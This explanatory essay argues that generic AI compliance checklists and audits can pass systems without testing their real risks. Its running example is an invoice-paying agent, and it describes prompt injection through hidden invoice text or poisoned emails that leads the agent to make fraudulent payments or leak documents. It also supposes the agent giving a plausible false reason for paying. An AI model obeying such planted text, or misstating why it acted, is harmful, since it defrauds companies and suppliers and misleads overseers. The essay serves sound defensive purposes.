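# Compliance checklists that test AI systems for the wrong risks

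## Checklists, audits and threat models

A compliance checklist for AI is a fixed list of questions or safeguards that an organisation works through, alone or with an outside auditor, to show that a system meets a standard, a law or a customer's terms. Companies that buy AI software send these lists to their vendors, and many companies also use them on the systems they build themselves. Organisations usually apply the same list to many systems, even though a chatbot, a hiring tool and a payment system fail in different ways. A system can therefore meet every item on the list without anyone having examined the failures that would do the most harm where it is used.

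Suppose a company's accounts department deploys an AI agent (an AI system that takes actions through tools over many steps) to read supplier emails and approve payments. Before launch, the company fills in a generic template, a fixed list written for many kinds of AI system and applied to each with little change. The template requires a bias test, a model card (a short document on what a model is for, how it was trained and where it performs poorly), a way to explain the system's decisions, a privacy notice and a named human overseer. The company completes all five items carefully and passes, but none of them covers what happens when an email contains instructions to the agent.

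Such an email is a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI system reads, so that the system follows them. A fraudster could add a line of white text to an invoice, telling the agent that the finance director has already approved the sum. Security specialists already know about this weakness. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, puts the hijacking of an agent's goals first in its 2026 list of risks for AI agents, according to FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. In its summary of the list, the security company Aikido writes that agents often cannot reliably separate instructions from data, and gives poisoned emails as one means of attack. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* illustrates another risk on the list with a similar example, in which an attacker tricks an invoice-processing agent into emailing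 sensitive documents to outsiders.

The five items are reasonable in themselves. The agent handles the names and bank details of suppliers' staff, so a privacy notice is appropriate, and a bias test might show that it delays payments to small firms. The overseer requirement comes closest to addressing the danger, but the form records only that somebody holds the role, not whether she sees payments before they are sent. The explanation method doesn't help either, because an agent that has obeyed a planted instruction can still give a plausible reason for paying, such as that the finance director approved the invoice.

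### The vocabulary of an audit

A control is a measure that should prevent, detect or limit a harm. For example, a rule that a person must release every payment to a new bank account is a control on the payment agent, and so is a log of the agent's approvals. A checklist sets out controls or questions with a space for an answer beside each, and checklist compliance means meeting every item as written. *Checklists and Information Security* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2012) quotes a warning from an earlier book by the security writer Adam Shostack and a co-author that checklists "compress complex issues into a list of simple questions", and that people who complete one may believe they have done the right thing without having dealt with the problems in depth.

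An audit examines a system or organisation against stated criteria and ends in a report. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), an international vocabulary for this kind of work, defines an audit as determining how far an object fulfils "specified requirements". A note adds that someone defines those requirements before the audit begins. For the payment agent, the requirements are the five items. An auditor who reports accurately on all five has done the whole job, and the form has no place to record a concern about the emails. A reviewer then considers whether the audit work was suitable and adequate, but again with regard to the specified requirements. None of these definitions requires anyone to ask whether the five items suit a system that pays out money.

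Attestation follows the review and consists of issuing a statement that the object fulfils the requirements. If the company issues the statement about its own agent, ISO/IEC call it a declaration. Certification is attestation by a third party, a body that is independent of the provider and has no interest in the object as a user. A certificate for the payment agent therefore means only that an outsider has confirmed the five items.

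Every such statement has a scope: the systems, functions, versions and period that the audit covers. The scope for the payment agent might be the agent as it ran from January to June, without the mail filter in front of it or the banking software behind it. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, security executive Lenny Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows an audit covered. He warns that if the scope is just "the agent", the certificate usually won't cover what the buyer uses.

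### What a threat model contains

All of these terms apply once the list of requirements has been chosen. A threat model gives reasons for choosing one list over another. It describes what could go wrong with a system, who or what could cause it, how it could happen and what harm would result.

The term "threat model" comes from computer security, and some definitions include an attacker. The *threat modeling* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, describes a form of risk assessment that models both how an attacker might strike a system and how its defenders might respond. Other definitions are broader. OWASP counts a failed storage device as a threat, as well as a deliberate attack. W3C's *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026), a draft from the consortium that develops web standards, uses even the word "attack" for more than intentional hostile acts. The broader sense suits the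 payment agent, which can lose money without an attacker.

A threat model for the agent might begin with these four rows.

| Asset | Source of harm | Route | Consequence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's cash | A fraudster posing as a supplier | Hidden text in an invoice tells the agent that a director has approved it | The company pays for goods it never ordered | The agent treats the text of an email as information and never as an order |
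| Money the company owes a supplier | A thief in control of the supplier's mailbox | A message gives new bank details | The thief receives the money and the supplier goes unpaid | Whoever writes from the supplier's address is the supplier |
| Contracts and price lists | A competitor | An email asks the agent to forward earlier correspondence | Confidential terms leak | The agent can send mail only to colleagues |
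| The company's cash | Nobody hostile: a supplier resends an unpaid invoice | The agent reads two copies as two invoices | The company pays twice | Every invoice carries a unique number |

W3C defines an asset as something of value to one or more stakeholders. Those stakeholders include people who never use the system. The guide recommends asking who is harmed when something goes wrong. In the second row, much of the harm may fall on the supplier, who had no say in choosing the agent or template.

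The assumptions in the last column deserve as much attention as the other entries, because the rest of the model holds only if they do. W3C advises treating each one as a possible threat by asking what follows if it fails. Aikido's summary casts doubt on the assumption in the first row. Writing that assumption down would have given someone a reason to test it, for instance by sending the agent an invoice with a planted instruction.

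The guide describes a web feature that lets a user confirm a payment of 10 dollars and gives the bank cryptographic evidence of the user's consent. A dishonest merchant might try to claim that the user had consented to 100 dollars. This threat arises from the feature's purpose, so an analyst finds it by following a payment step by step and asking what could go wrong at each step. A checklist written for other features would probably not include it.

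A threat model can be incomplete too. W3C prefers a manageable set of important threats to a long catalogue that nobody maintains, but it asks modellers to record what they leave out. If the company decided to ignore dishonest employees, a colleague could read that decision and dispute it, whereas the template omits hostile emails without anyone having decided to.

Specialists complained about checklists that replace this kind of thinking long before AI agents existed. In an exchange among network operators, one suggested that the larger question was what they were trying to protect, and from what. Bellovin (2007), a computer scientist at Columbia University, agreed and blamed security people who use checklists, "and old ones at that", instead of thinking.

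### Four ways a passed audit can mislead

False assurance is more confidence in a system's safety than the evidence supports. A passed audit can produce it in several ways, each with its own remedy. Suppose the template had a sixth item, "Does the agent ignore instructions in incoming email?"

The company might falsely answer "yes" without having run the test, and free-text forms make this easy. Matt Honea, head of security at the health AI company Hippocratic AI, complains in SecurityWeek's *Timeless Compliance* that nobody can tell the answers of a vendor with a mature programme from those of a vendor with a good technical writer. He proposes asking only for things a vendor can show, such as a log or a test report, which a company that never ran the test would have to forge.

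A company can also run a relevant test badly. A tester sends one email reading "Pay this invoice immediately", sees the agent decline, and writes "yes" on the checklist in good faith. She has not tried hidden text, an attachment or a message that imitates the company's own approval notices. A more skilful tester who repeats the check will find the fault.

A relevant and thorough check can still be out of date, for example if a tester assesses an agent in March and the company moves it to a new model in May. According to Honea's SecurityWeek column, a statement about a model's behaviour no longer holds as soon as someone changes the model version, the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) or the temperature (a setting for how much the model's output varies). Comparing dates and version numbers will at least raise the suspicion that a check is out of date. The usual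 remedy is to repeat the assessment systematically so that the statement stays valid, which ISO/IEC call surveillance.

Without the sixth item, the company has still answered the other five honestly, competent people did the work, and nothing has changed since. The remaining problem is a mismatch, in which somebody carries out a check correctly but the check doesn't cover the harms this system can cause. A mismatch is harder to see than a false, careless or stale answer because every answer on the form is true. Those other answers disagree with the facts about the system as it now runs, so an inspector who investigates one may notice the problem. With the payment agent, the inspector finds the overseer at her desk, reruns the bias test and gets the same figures. She can keep confirming answers, but she would get the same results whether or not the agent obeys a fraudster's email, so none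 of them should change her estimate of that danger.

The usual ways of tightening an audit therefore don't fix a mismatch between the checklist and the system's risks. Requiring evidence catches false answers, better auditors catch careless work, and annual renewal catches stale results. All of these can make the certificate more credible even if the checklist still doesn't cover email. To notice the gap, the inspector has to compare the checklist with a threat model, which a company that relied on the checklist may never have written.

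The line between a mismatch and a badly done check is not always clear. If the template included a broad item such as "Is the system secure against misuse?", it would cover hostile emails, and a company that answered by describing its password policy would have done a relevant check badly. Broad wording makes a checklist fit more systems, but whoever fills it in then has to do the threat modeling.

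### Five documents behind the checklists

Many items on AI checklists come from a few standards and laws, which differ in what they examine. ISO/IEC's vocabulary allows for these differences, since the object of an assessment can be a product, a process or a whole organisation.

SOC 2 is an examination of an organisation that provides services to others. An independent accounting firm reports on the organisation's controls, using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. *What Is SOC 2 Compliance?* (Pierce, 2026) explains that a Type 2 report covers both the design of the controls and how they operate over time. The examination always includes security, and management chooses whether to add other categories, such as privacy or "processing integrity". Processing integrity, which Baker Tilly define partly as accurate and authorised processing, is the category closest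 to the payment agent's problem. The examination produces a report rather than a certificate, as arc42's *SOC 2* points out, though people speak loosely of SOC 2 certification.

An assessment under PCI DSS, the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, also examines an organisation, but only the systems and procedures that handle payment card data. An agent that pays suppliers by bank transfer and never handles card numbers would fall outside the standard. A book quoted on Shostack + Friends Blog describes frameworks such as PCI as "built around checklists".

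ISO/IEC 42001 (*Information technology*, 2023) covers an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines it uses to govern its AI. The standard applies to organisations of any size that provide or use AI products. Accredited bodies can certify an organisation against it, but Zeltser notes that it targets the management system, not the behaviour of an agent.

The NIST AI Risk Management Framework also deals with the process by which an organisation identifies, measures and handles the risks of its AI. It is voluntary guidance and has, in Zeltser's words, "no direct certification path". A vendor that says it follows the framework is describing its own working methods.

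The EU AI Act's high-risk requirements apply to the individual AI system as a product, though they also prescribe processes for its provider. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, the provider must analyse the system's foreseeable risks in its intended use, consider foreseeable misuse, and test against metrics and thresholds that suit the purpose. The Commission's *Article 15* page adds a requirement for resilience against outsiders who try to alter a system's outputs, which is broad enough to cover a hostile email. These duties do not apply yet. The law firm Cooley reports that an amending regulation of July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed areas of use and to 2 August 2028 for AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products. Even then, they would probably not cover the payment agent, because paying a company's suppliers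 falls under none of the listed areas. In INNOQ's summary of the Act's Annex III, those areas include biometrics, education, employment, credit scoring, justice and elections.

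## How a generic template reaches a system it does not fit

Most vendors respond to these standards and laws indirectly, by filling in a customer's questionnaire. The questionnaire usually comes from a list of controls, which comes from a standard or a law. At each stage somebody rewrites the text to suit more organisations, usually without any particular system in mind.

The item in the payment agent's template that required a named human overseer began as a broader idea. The EU's 2019 ethics guidelines put "human agency and oversight" first among seven principles of trustworthy AI (McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues, *Trust and Transparency in AI*, 2025). Article 14 of the EU AI Act later turned the principle into a duty for high-risk systems, requiring oversight commensurate with a system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The table traces this requirement down to a vendor's filed answer,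 using invented but typical wording. One step is a crosswalk, a table that matches the items of one standard to those of another.

| Step | Wording | What the wording leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | People should be able to oversee an AI system and overrule it | Which people, and which of the system's actions |
| Law or framework | Oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context | What would suit this system, which the provider has to work out |
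| Control list | The organisation assigns a person to oversee each AI system | Whether the oversight suits the risks |
| Crosswalk | This control matches the law's article on human oversight | How much of the article the control covers |
| Vendor questionnaire | Do you maintain human oversight of your AI? | Which system and which actions the buyer is worried about |
| Filed answer | Yes | Whether anyone sees a payment before it goes out |

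Requirements lose the most connection to a system's particular risks when the law is turned into a list of controls. An assessor has to understand a system to decide whether its oversight suits its risks, but anyone can check whether a company has appointed an overseer. Standards writers deliberately replace judgments like the first with checks like the second, because auditors need something definite to examine. *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, by the law firm CMS, describes how a draft European standard turned Article 17 of the Act, on quality management, into controls that organisations can "implement and audit".

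Even a careful crosswalk only compares two texts, without examining any AI system. In *EU AI Act*, Saxton (2026) matches 31 items from the Act to controls in his own framework for companies that adopt AI. He judges that his controls meet 17 of the items directly and 13 partly, and he deliberately leaves one out. He also adds notes and rates his confidence in each match. A company that used his table to answer a yes-or-no questionnaire could not record the 13 partial matches as partial.

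### Standards that ask for fitting

Users are meant to adapt the documents at the top of the chain. Under ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation assesses its AI risks, decides which controls it needs, and compares them with a reference list in the standard to make sure it has overlooked nothing. It then writes a statement of applicability, which gives a reason for including or leaving out each control. It may also add its own controls. The company with the payment agent could have added a control requiring a person to confirm all new bank details, and given hostile email as the reason.

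NIST's AI Risk Management Framework allows for the same work through profiles. A profile applies the framework's general outcomes to one setting, such as hiring, based on the user's requirements, risk tolerance and resources. NIST has also begun writing overlays, which adapt its security controls to particular kinds of AI system.

The duties in the AI Act depend on a system's intended purpose, which includes the context and conditions of use. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists high-risk uses, such as sorting CVs for recruitment, rather than high-risk models. The same language model could therefore fall under the high-risk rules when it sorts CVs but not when it drafts advertisements.

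This reasoning tends to stay with the organisation that did it. A customer who asks only whether a vendor holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gets a "yes" without the statement of applicability. That statement might show that the vendor left out a control the customer needs, for a reason that made sense for a different product.

McCormack and colleagues interviewed 15 people in Ireland and the UK whose companies use AI in their core business. Ten complained of "having to have blind faith in third-party compliance", and eleven of relying too much on good faith and assumptions. The researchers recruited through their own professional networks, so these numbers are weak evidence of how common the problem is. But six of the 15 worked in IT infrastructure or security, where people might be expected to check third-party compliance.

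### One questionnaire for two vendors

Matt Honea writes in a 2026 SecurityWeek column that he has seen the same 300-question addendum go to a vendor with a marketing chatbot and to a vendor of clinical decision support, software that helps clinicians choose a diagnosis or treatment. The chatbot might misstate a price, while the clinical software might miss a dangerous drug interaction. Honea thinks the trouble starts when people turn the frameworks into questionnaires, most of which don't distinguish between levels of risk. He doesn't blame the frameworks themselves, which he thinks largely agree with one another.

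Honea writes as a vendor's security chief, and vendors, who have to fill in these forms, would benefit if customers asked fewer questions. He doesn't name the sender of the addendum or say how often he has seen this happen, so his story shows that the practice exists but not how common it is.

He proposes five tests for any question in an AI assessment:

1. The vendor can answer it with evidence instead of an essay.
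2. It suits the system's level of risk. A limited-risk internal tool might get ten questions, and a system that touches patient data or financial decisions the full set.
3. Where possible, the answer is a number or a plain yes or no.
4. A bad answer would change the buyer's decision.
5. The vendor can reuse the same evidence for NIST, ISO and EU requests, with the help of published crosswalks.

Under these tests, "Do you maintain human oversight of your AI?" might become "What share of last month's payments did a person approve before release?", with a request for the log. If the answer were zero, many buyers would decide against the purchase. Honea thinks the fourth test alone would eliminate half the questions in most questionnaires he has seen.

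The tests are better at removing useless questions than at supplying missing ones. Honea would replace "Describe your approach to model security" with a request for logged settings, such as the model version, the temperature and the limits on output length. A buyer could get a perfect log of these settings for the payment agent and still not know whether it obeys instructions in an invoice. Sorting by risk doesn't solve this either, since the payment agent and the clinical software would both get the full set of questions even though they fail in different ways. Honea comes closer in a short list of the questions he thinks matter most. One is where the human oversight points are and what the system can do without one, and an honest answer about the payment agent would have to mention payments.

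### How the four-fifths rule spread

A reader may notice that a phrase like "maintain human oversight" is vague, but is less likely to notice that a number doesn't fit the system, because the number looks equally precise for any system.

The US four-fifths rule comes from 1978 federal guidelines on how employers select staff. It compares each group's selection rate with the highest group's rate. If an employer hires 50 of 100 male applicants and 35 of 100 female applicants, the ratio is 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70. Under the guidelines, federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact on the group with the lower rate.

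Even in hiring, the rule was only a rough guide. Kaye and Dixon (2023) point out in *Risky Analysis*, a review for the non-profit World Privacy Forum, that under the guidelines a smaller difference may count as adverse impact and a larger one may not. In June 2023 the chair of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission called the rule "a check" that investigators use at the start of an inquiry.

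An investigator needs that freedom because the ratio does not account for sample size. An employer that hires 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women has a ratio of 0.60 and fails, although chance could easily explain the gap. An employer that hires 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,100 of 10,000 women has a ratio of 0.82 and passes with a gap that chance could not plausibly explain.

A 2015 computer science paper used the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb for American hiring investigations, to define a measure of disparate impact, the legal term for a neutral-looking practice that disadvantages a protected group. Programmers built the measure into fairness software, including one algorithm in IBM's toolkit AI Fairness 360. Public bodies then cited the software in their guidance. According to Kaye and Dixon, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, a financial regulator, names AI Fairness 360 in its method for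 assessing fairness and also refers to the four-fifths rule itself.

Suppose a bank applies the ratio to a system that flags payments as possible fraud. The system flags 2% of one group's payments and 1% of another's. If the bank compares the rates of flagged payments, the ratio is 0.50 and the system fails badly. If it compares the rates of payments that went through, the ratio is 98 / 99, or about 0.99, and the same system passes. This ambiguity rarely arises in hiring, because applicants want to be selected. A bank that adopts only the threshold has to decide which outcome to count, and it may end up using a toolkit's default setting instead.

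In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst and colleagues (2019) call this kind of mistake the portability trap, which is the failure to see that a technical solution designed for one social setting may mislead or do harm in another. The paper connects the trap to the training of computer scientists, who learn to value code that works in many settings. Such code has to omit the details of any one setting.

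### What the World Privacy Forum found

Kaye and Dixon reviewed more than 30 AI governance tools and related documents, mainly from governments and international bodies. Eighteen met their full definition of a governance tool. Seven of those 18 mentioned, recommended or incorporated at least one of three measures that researchers have criticised as unsuitable for judging AI systems. The three measures were the four-fifths rule, SHAP and LIME. SHAP and LIME estimate how much each input contributed to a model's output.

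This finding is narrower than it may sound, because a mention was enough for a tool to count. The US Government Accountability Office is among the seven for citing AI Fairness 360 as an example of guidance. The OECD's online catalogue counts as one tool, although 15 of its entries feature a disputed measure. Only four of the seven have any connection with the four-fifths rule, mostly through software that includes it. The privacy association IAPP's *The well-intentioned debiasing methods that hamper AI governance tools* reported that more than a third of the tools "had critical flaws", a stronger claim than the count supports. The review shows that official guidance had spread these measures, often with no explanation of where they apply, but not how many AI systems went through the wrong test as a result.

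Chile is among the seven because its standard bidding terms mention LIME, but its procurement rules also contain a remedy. They direct public bodies to evaluate the fairness metrics as well as the system, and under the accompanying guidance the public buyer, not the vendor, chooses the metrics.

More recent work suggests that a common procedure may transfer better than a common measure. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) wrote a standard set of interview questions and a scoring rubric, then tried them on a large company's tool for tagging documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. They report that the materials were usable in both settings and revealed problems specific to each system. The evidence is early, since the researchers ran both trials themselves and added only six interviews with experts. If the result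 holds up, a likely reason is that assessors who talk to the people who build and use a system learn things a questionnaire would miss.

### Why organisations keep using templates

Fitting an assessment to each system takes time and expertise. Kim and colleagues point out that many organisations lack the resources to design their own frameworks, and that standard training and accreditation for AI auditors are still at an early stage. Eight of the 15 people whom McCormack and colleagues interviewed also named a lack of tools for assessing AI. A purchasing department with hundreds of vendors can send them all the same form far more easily than it can find someone to write and judge a separate one for each.

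A shared form also lets buyers compare vendors. Despite his complaints in SecurityWeek, Honea wants more standardisation in the form of a model card with fixed fields, which could replace the first fifty questions of every assessment. He cites SOC 2 as a precedent and thinks it succeeded because everyone agreed on what the report looks like, so one document could satisfy a thousand customers. A common format works well for facts that every buyer needs, such as how long a vendor keeps data, but less well for questions that only some buyers have reason to ask, such as how the payment agent handles hostile invoices.

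Templates are also easier to defend after something goes wrong. A manager who used the industry's usual checklist can say she did what everyone else does, while one who wrote her own has to justify every omission.

EU law formally gives a similar advantage to providers that follow harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal lists such a standard, following it creates a presumption of conformity with the matching duties in the AI Act (Data Protection Report, *The EU AI Act*, 2026), so authorities start by assuming that the provider complies. A provider may use its own methods instead, but then it has to show that they meet those duties.

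### The AI Act's timetable and missing standards

Most of the harmonised standards for high-risk AI do not exist yet. The Commission requested them in May 2023 from two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, which missed both the first deadline of April 2025 and the second deadline. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, gives the second deadline as August 2025, while a paper from the Council of the EU gives it as August 2026.

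This delay was one reason for the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley.

By October 2026 CEN and CENELEC had completed one harmonised standard, EN 18286, whose harmonised status took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The standard specifies how a provider should run its quality management system, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as "not specific to any sector". A provider that follows it can expect a presumption of conformity for its management system, but the presumption does not cover a particular product's resistance to attack.

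The standards that more closely address a system's own risks are still drafts. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) went out to national members for comment in May 2026. So did a draft on cybersecurity, which iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* page lists for publication on 12 January 2027. According to its summary, this draft sets criteria for deciding whether a particular measure adequately meets a goal related to a vulnerability. Applying them would require some of the tailoring to a particular system that control lists leave out. For now, a provider preparing for December 2027 has a finished text for its paperwork but only drafts for testing its system against attack, so it may well begin with the paperwork.

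CEN and CENELEC have also shortened their procedure, a decision that CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes as exceptional and temporary. A draft that gets a positive result in the comment round can skip the formal vote, and the committee then deals with the comments in the next version. The first edition may therefore still contain a requirement even if a commenter has pointed out that it makes no sense for some kind of system. According to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called on the Commission on 27 November 2026 to make the development of the standards more transparent.

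## How much a passed check should raise confidence

How much a vendor's passed audit should raise a buyer's confidence depends mainly on how often a system with a serious flaw would also pass.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this precise. It is easiest to use with odds. If a system has a 20% chance of a serious flaw, the odds that it is sound are 80 to 20, or 4 to 1. A pass changes them as follows:

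odds of sound after the pass = odds of sound before × P(pass given sound) / P(pass given flawed)

The likelihood ratio is the probability that a sound system would pass the check divided by the probability that a flawed system would pass it. It measures how strongly a pass supports the conclusion that a system is sound.

Suppose the flaw is a tendency to obey instructions hidden in invoices, and a tester sends the payment agent a varied set of such invoices. Sound agents pass 95% of the time and flawed ones 20% of the time, so the likelihood ratio for a pass is 0.95 / 0.20 = 4.75. A pass raises the odds that the agent is sound from 4:1 to 19:1, which lowers the chance of the flaw from 20% to 5%. A failure would have raised it to 80%.

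Now suppose the company checks only that the agent has a privacy notice, and that sound and flawed agents both pass 95% of the time. The ratio is 1, so a pass leaves the chance of the flaw at 20%. Passing forty checks like this also leaves it at 20%, because each one multiplies the odds by 1. A perfect record will still look like an achievement, since only about 13% of agents will pass all forty if the results are independent of one another.

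A likelihood ratio relates to a particular flaw. A bias test with a ratio of 1 for hidden instructions may have a high ratio for unfair delays to small suppliers. A pass can also be indirect evidence, because a company that keeps its paperwork in order may be more careful about security too. If 95% of sound agents and 90% of flawed ones have a privacy notice, passing a check for one lowers the chance of the flaw from 20% to about 19%. Forty independent checks of that kind would bring it below 3%. In practice they would hardly be independent, since all forty would reflect the same orderly paperwork, so the later ones would add very little.

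*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) gives the general rule that a second piece of evidence adds most when it would be unlikely, given the first piece, if the claim were false. Sending the payment agent the same test invoices again would add little, because a flawed agent that resisted them once would probably resist them again. A second test using an attachment or a forged approval notice would be better.

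### Evidence that only looks relevant

In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) trace the use of the likelihood ratio as a measure of evidence to the wartime codebreaking of Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who used its logarithm as the "weight of evidence". Bloomfield and Rushby want people who argue that a system is safe to apply the same idea by asking whether each piece of evidence would look different if the claim were false.

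Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a test oracle, the means of judging whether a program's output in a test is correct. An engineer claims that the oracle is sound because colleagues validated it extensively against the previous version of the system. If the requirements have changed even a little since then, the old validation doesn't show how the oracle handles the new ones. Bloomfield and Rushby give this evidence no weight unless the engineer knows more about how the oracle works.

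*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes a similar argument among its examples. Two earlier versions of a language model have run safely for over a year, and the new version does at least as well on their safety benchmarks, so the developer infers that it is safe too. According to the paper, confidence in such an inference depends on how representative the test conditions are. If the new version has a dangerous capability that the earlier ones lacked, and the benchmarks don't test for it, the new version would score just as well as a safe one.

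Auditors rarely know how often flawed systems pass their checks, so the percentages in these calculations are usually guesses. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise against assigning numbers and think "low", "medium" and "high" are enough to expose weak evidence. Barrett and colleagues found it difficult to put numbers on part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.

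They also found that doubts accumulate quickly. Their fragment, about the misuse of an AI system for cyberattacks, had seven components, and 95% confidence in its conclusion required about 99.3% confidence in each one. With 95% confidence in each, confidence in the conclusion would fall to about 70%. These results assume that the components are independent and must all hold, and the researchers note that an argument with several separate lines of support might justify more confidence. Still, a buyer who has reduced the chance of one flaw to 5% should not conclude that the whole agent is 95% likely to be safe.

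### Coverage by expected harm

Some flaws matter far more than others, so a buyer also needs to know how much of the likely harm the checks deal with. Counting completed items gives a poor answer, because a privacy notice counts for as much as a test that prevents a large theft. A better measure of coverage is the share of a system's expected harm that the checks address. The harm that remains is:

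residual harm = sum over all hazards of probability × loss × (1 − share the checks remove)

The table applies this to the payment agent over one year. All the figures are illustrative.

| Hazard | Probability | Loss | Expected loss | Share the checks remove | Expected loss remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected payment instructions | 10% | $500,000 | $50,000 | 0% | $50,000 |
| Mistaken approvals | 30% | $20,000 | $6,000 | 80% | $1,200 |
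| Offensive text in emails | 5% | $40,000 | $2,000 | 80% | $400 |
| Total | | | $58,000 | | $51,600 |

The checks address two of the three hazards and work well on both, but about 89% of the expected loss remains. Perfecting them would save only another $1,600. A mediocre check that removed half the loss from injected instructions would save $25,000, almost four times as much as the two good checks together. (A check removes a loss only if somebody acts on what it finds, so the shares in the table depend on repairs as well as on testing.)

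The result depends heavily on the probability of an injected instruction in the first row. If it were 1% instead of 10%, the expected loss would be $13,000, and about 51% of it would remain after the checks.

Expected loss has other weaknesses. It treats one loss of $500,000 as equal to 25 losses of $20,000, although the single loss might bankrupt a small company. The company might also leave out losses that fall on other people, such as a supplier whose money goes to a thief. And a hazard that nobody has thought of adds nothing to the sum, so the true coverage may be lower than calculated.

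### When a certificate is bad news

A likelihood ratio can also be below 1, and then a certificate should make a buyer less confident. This can happen if a certificate is easy to get and the firms that most want it have something to hide. Economists call this adverse selection. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) looked for it among websites that paid the company TRUSTe for its privacy seal.

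Edelman, then at Harvard Business School, took about half a million of the web's most popular sites and compared TRUSTe's members with the rest. To judge how the sites behaved, he used data from SiteAdvisor, a firm that tested websites automatically. Its systems entered a new email address in each web form and counted the messages each address received. They also installed the programs the sites offered and scanned for spyware.

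By this measure, 50 of the 924 certified sites (5.4%) were untrustworthy, compared with 13,148 of the 528,457 uncertified sites (2.5%). These figures imply a likelihood ratio of about 0.45, so learning that TRUSTe had certified a site should have lowered a visitor's odds that it was trustworthy from about 39:1 to about 17:1. Most certified sites were still trustworthy, but the seal was a reason for slightly more caution.

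Edelman repeated the comparison using only sites that offered downloads or email sign-up forms, because certified sites might have been more complex, with more features that could fail an automated test. Certification was still associated with lower trustworthiness, though the estimated effect was smaller. The association also held when he controlled for a site's popularity and for whether its address ended in .com or .org.

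Visitors should learn to ignore a seal like this, but Edelman suggests that it can survive because some people learn slowly and judge it by its early members. In line with this, he found that none of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006. He had no record of how the sites behaved in earlier years, so he assumed that they had always behaved as they did when SiteAdvisor tested them.

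A competing seal, BBBOnLine, did better, with 3 untrustworthy sites out of 287. It required applicants to belong to a local Better Business Bureau, which had its own requirements, whereas TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments. But with only three untrustworthy sites, chance could explain BBBOnLine's advantage over uncertified sites. Its stricter process was also slow, and the programme later closed to new applicants.

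TRUSTe's privacy seal set no limits on software downloads or on the volume of email, two of the main things SiteAdvisor measured, so a site could meet every TRUSTe requirement and still fill a visitor's inbox with junk. The study is a good illustration of a mismatch between what the seal required and what SiteAdvisor measured, but it is weaker evidence that TRUSTe did its own checks badly. Edelman defends the comparison by arguing that users take a seal as a sign of good business practice in general. He also discloses that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

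On its blog, TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of the study. It said that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification, that every certified site had to make changes first, and that SiteAdvisor sometimes erred towards rating sites untrustworthy. It added that one of four sites Edelman had singled out was on its customer list only because of a database error. One such error would barely change the result, but several might, since the finding is based on 50 sites.

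The study cannot show why the certified sites were worse. Sites that collect many email addresses may have more reason to display a privacy seal and more opportunity to send junk mail, even if they didn't get the seal to hide anything. The ratio also comes from websites in 2006 and doesn't apply to AI certificates today. But researchers could make the same comparison for AI by counting incidents among certified and uncertified vendors.

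### How false assurance does harm

Overconfidence in a system causes harm when someone acts on it. Suppose a clerk reads every invoice before the payment agent pays it, which cuts the expected loss to injected instructions from $50,000 to $20,000 a year. If the agent passes the five-item template and the company therefore moves the clerk to other work, the expected loss rises by $30,000 a year, even though the agent hasn't changed.

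This kind of lost vigilance is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020), in *Compliance Cautions*, a study of three US security standards, raise the possibility that standards give security staff a false sense of security. They also write that many organisations do their compliance work just before an audit and then neglect security until the next one, but they cite an earlier source for this and did not measure it themselves.

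A second worry is that organisations shift their effort towards whatever auditors examine. Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, made the best-known argument of this kind in *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997). He argued that auditors often examine an organisation's internal controls instead of the work itself, and that organisations respond by producing the records auditors want to see. He called audits rituals because they can reassure outsiders even when they reveal little about the work.

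On this view, the company with the payment agent might spend its time improving the model card, which an auditor will read, while nobody looks at the mail filter. Power's argument is an interpretation of how auditing spread, and he did not measure how much effort shifted. Stevens and colleagues report that one organisation they worked with had assigned 10% of its workforce solely to compliance. That is a large share of staff, but the figure doesn't show whether those people would otherwise have done more useful security work.

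In *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, Power (2019) sets out a model of how organisations come to produce audit trails, and concludes that auditing does not inherently undermine what an organisation values and may even support it. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, Power (2024) offers this model as an answer to critics who asked by what mechanism the effects he had described persist and change.

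### The expectation gap

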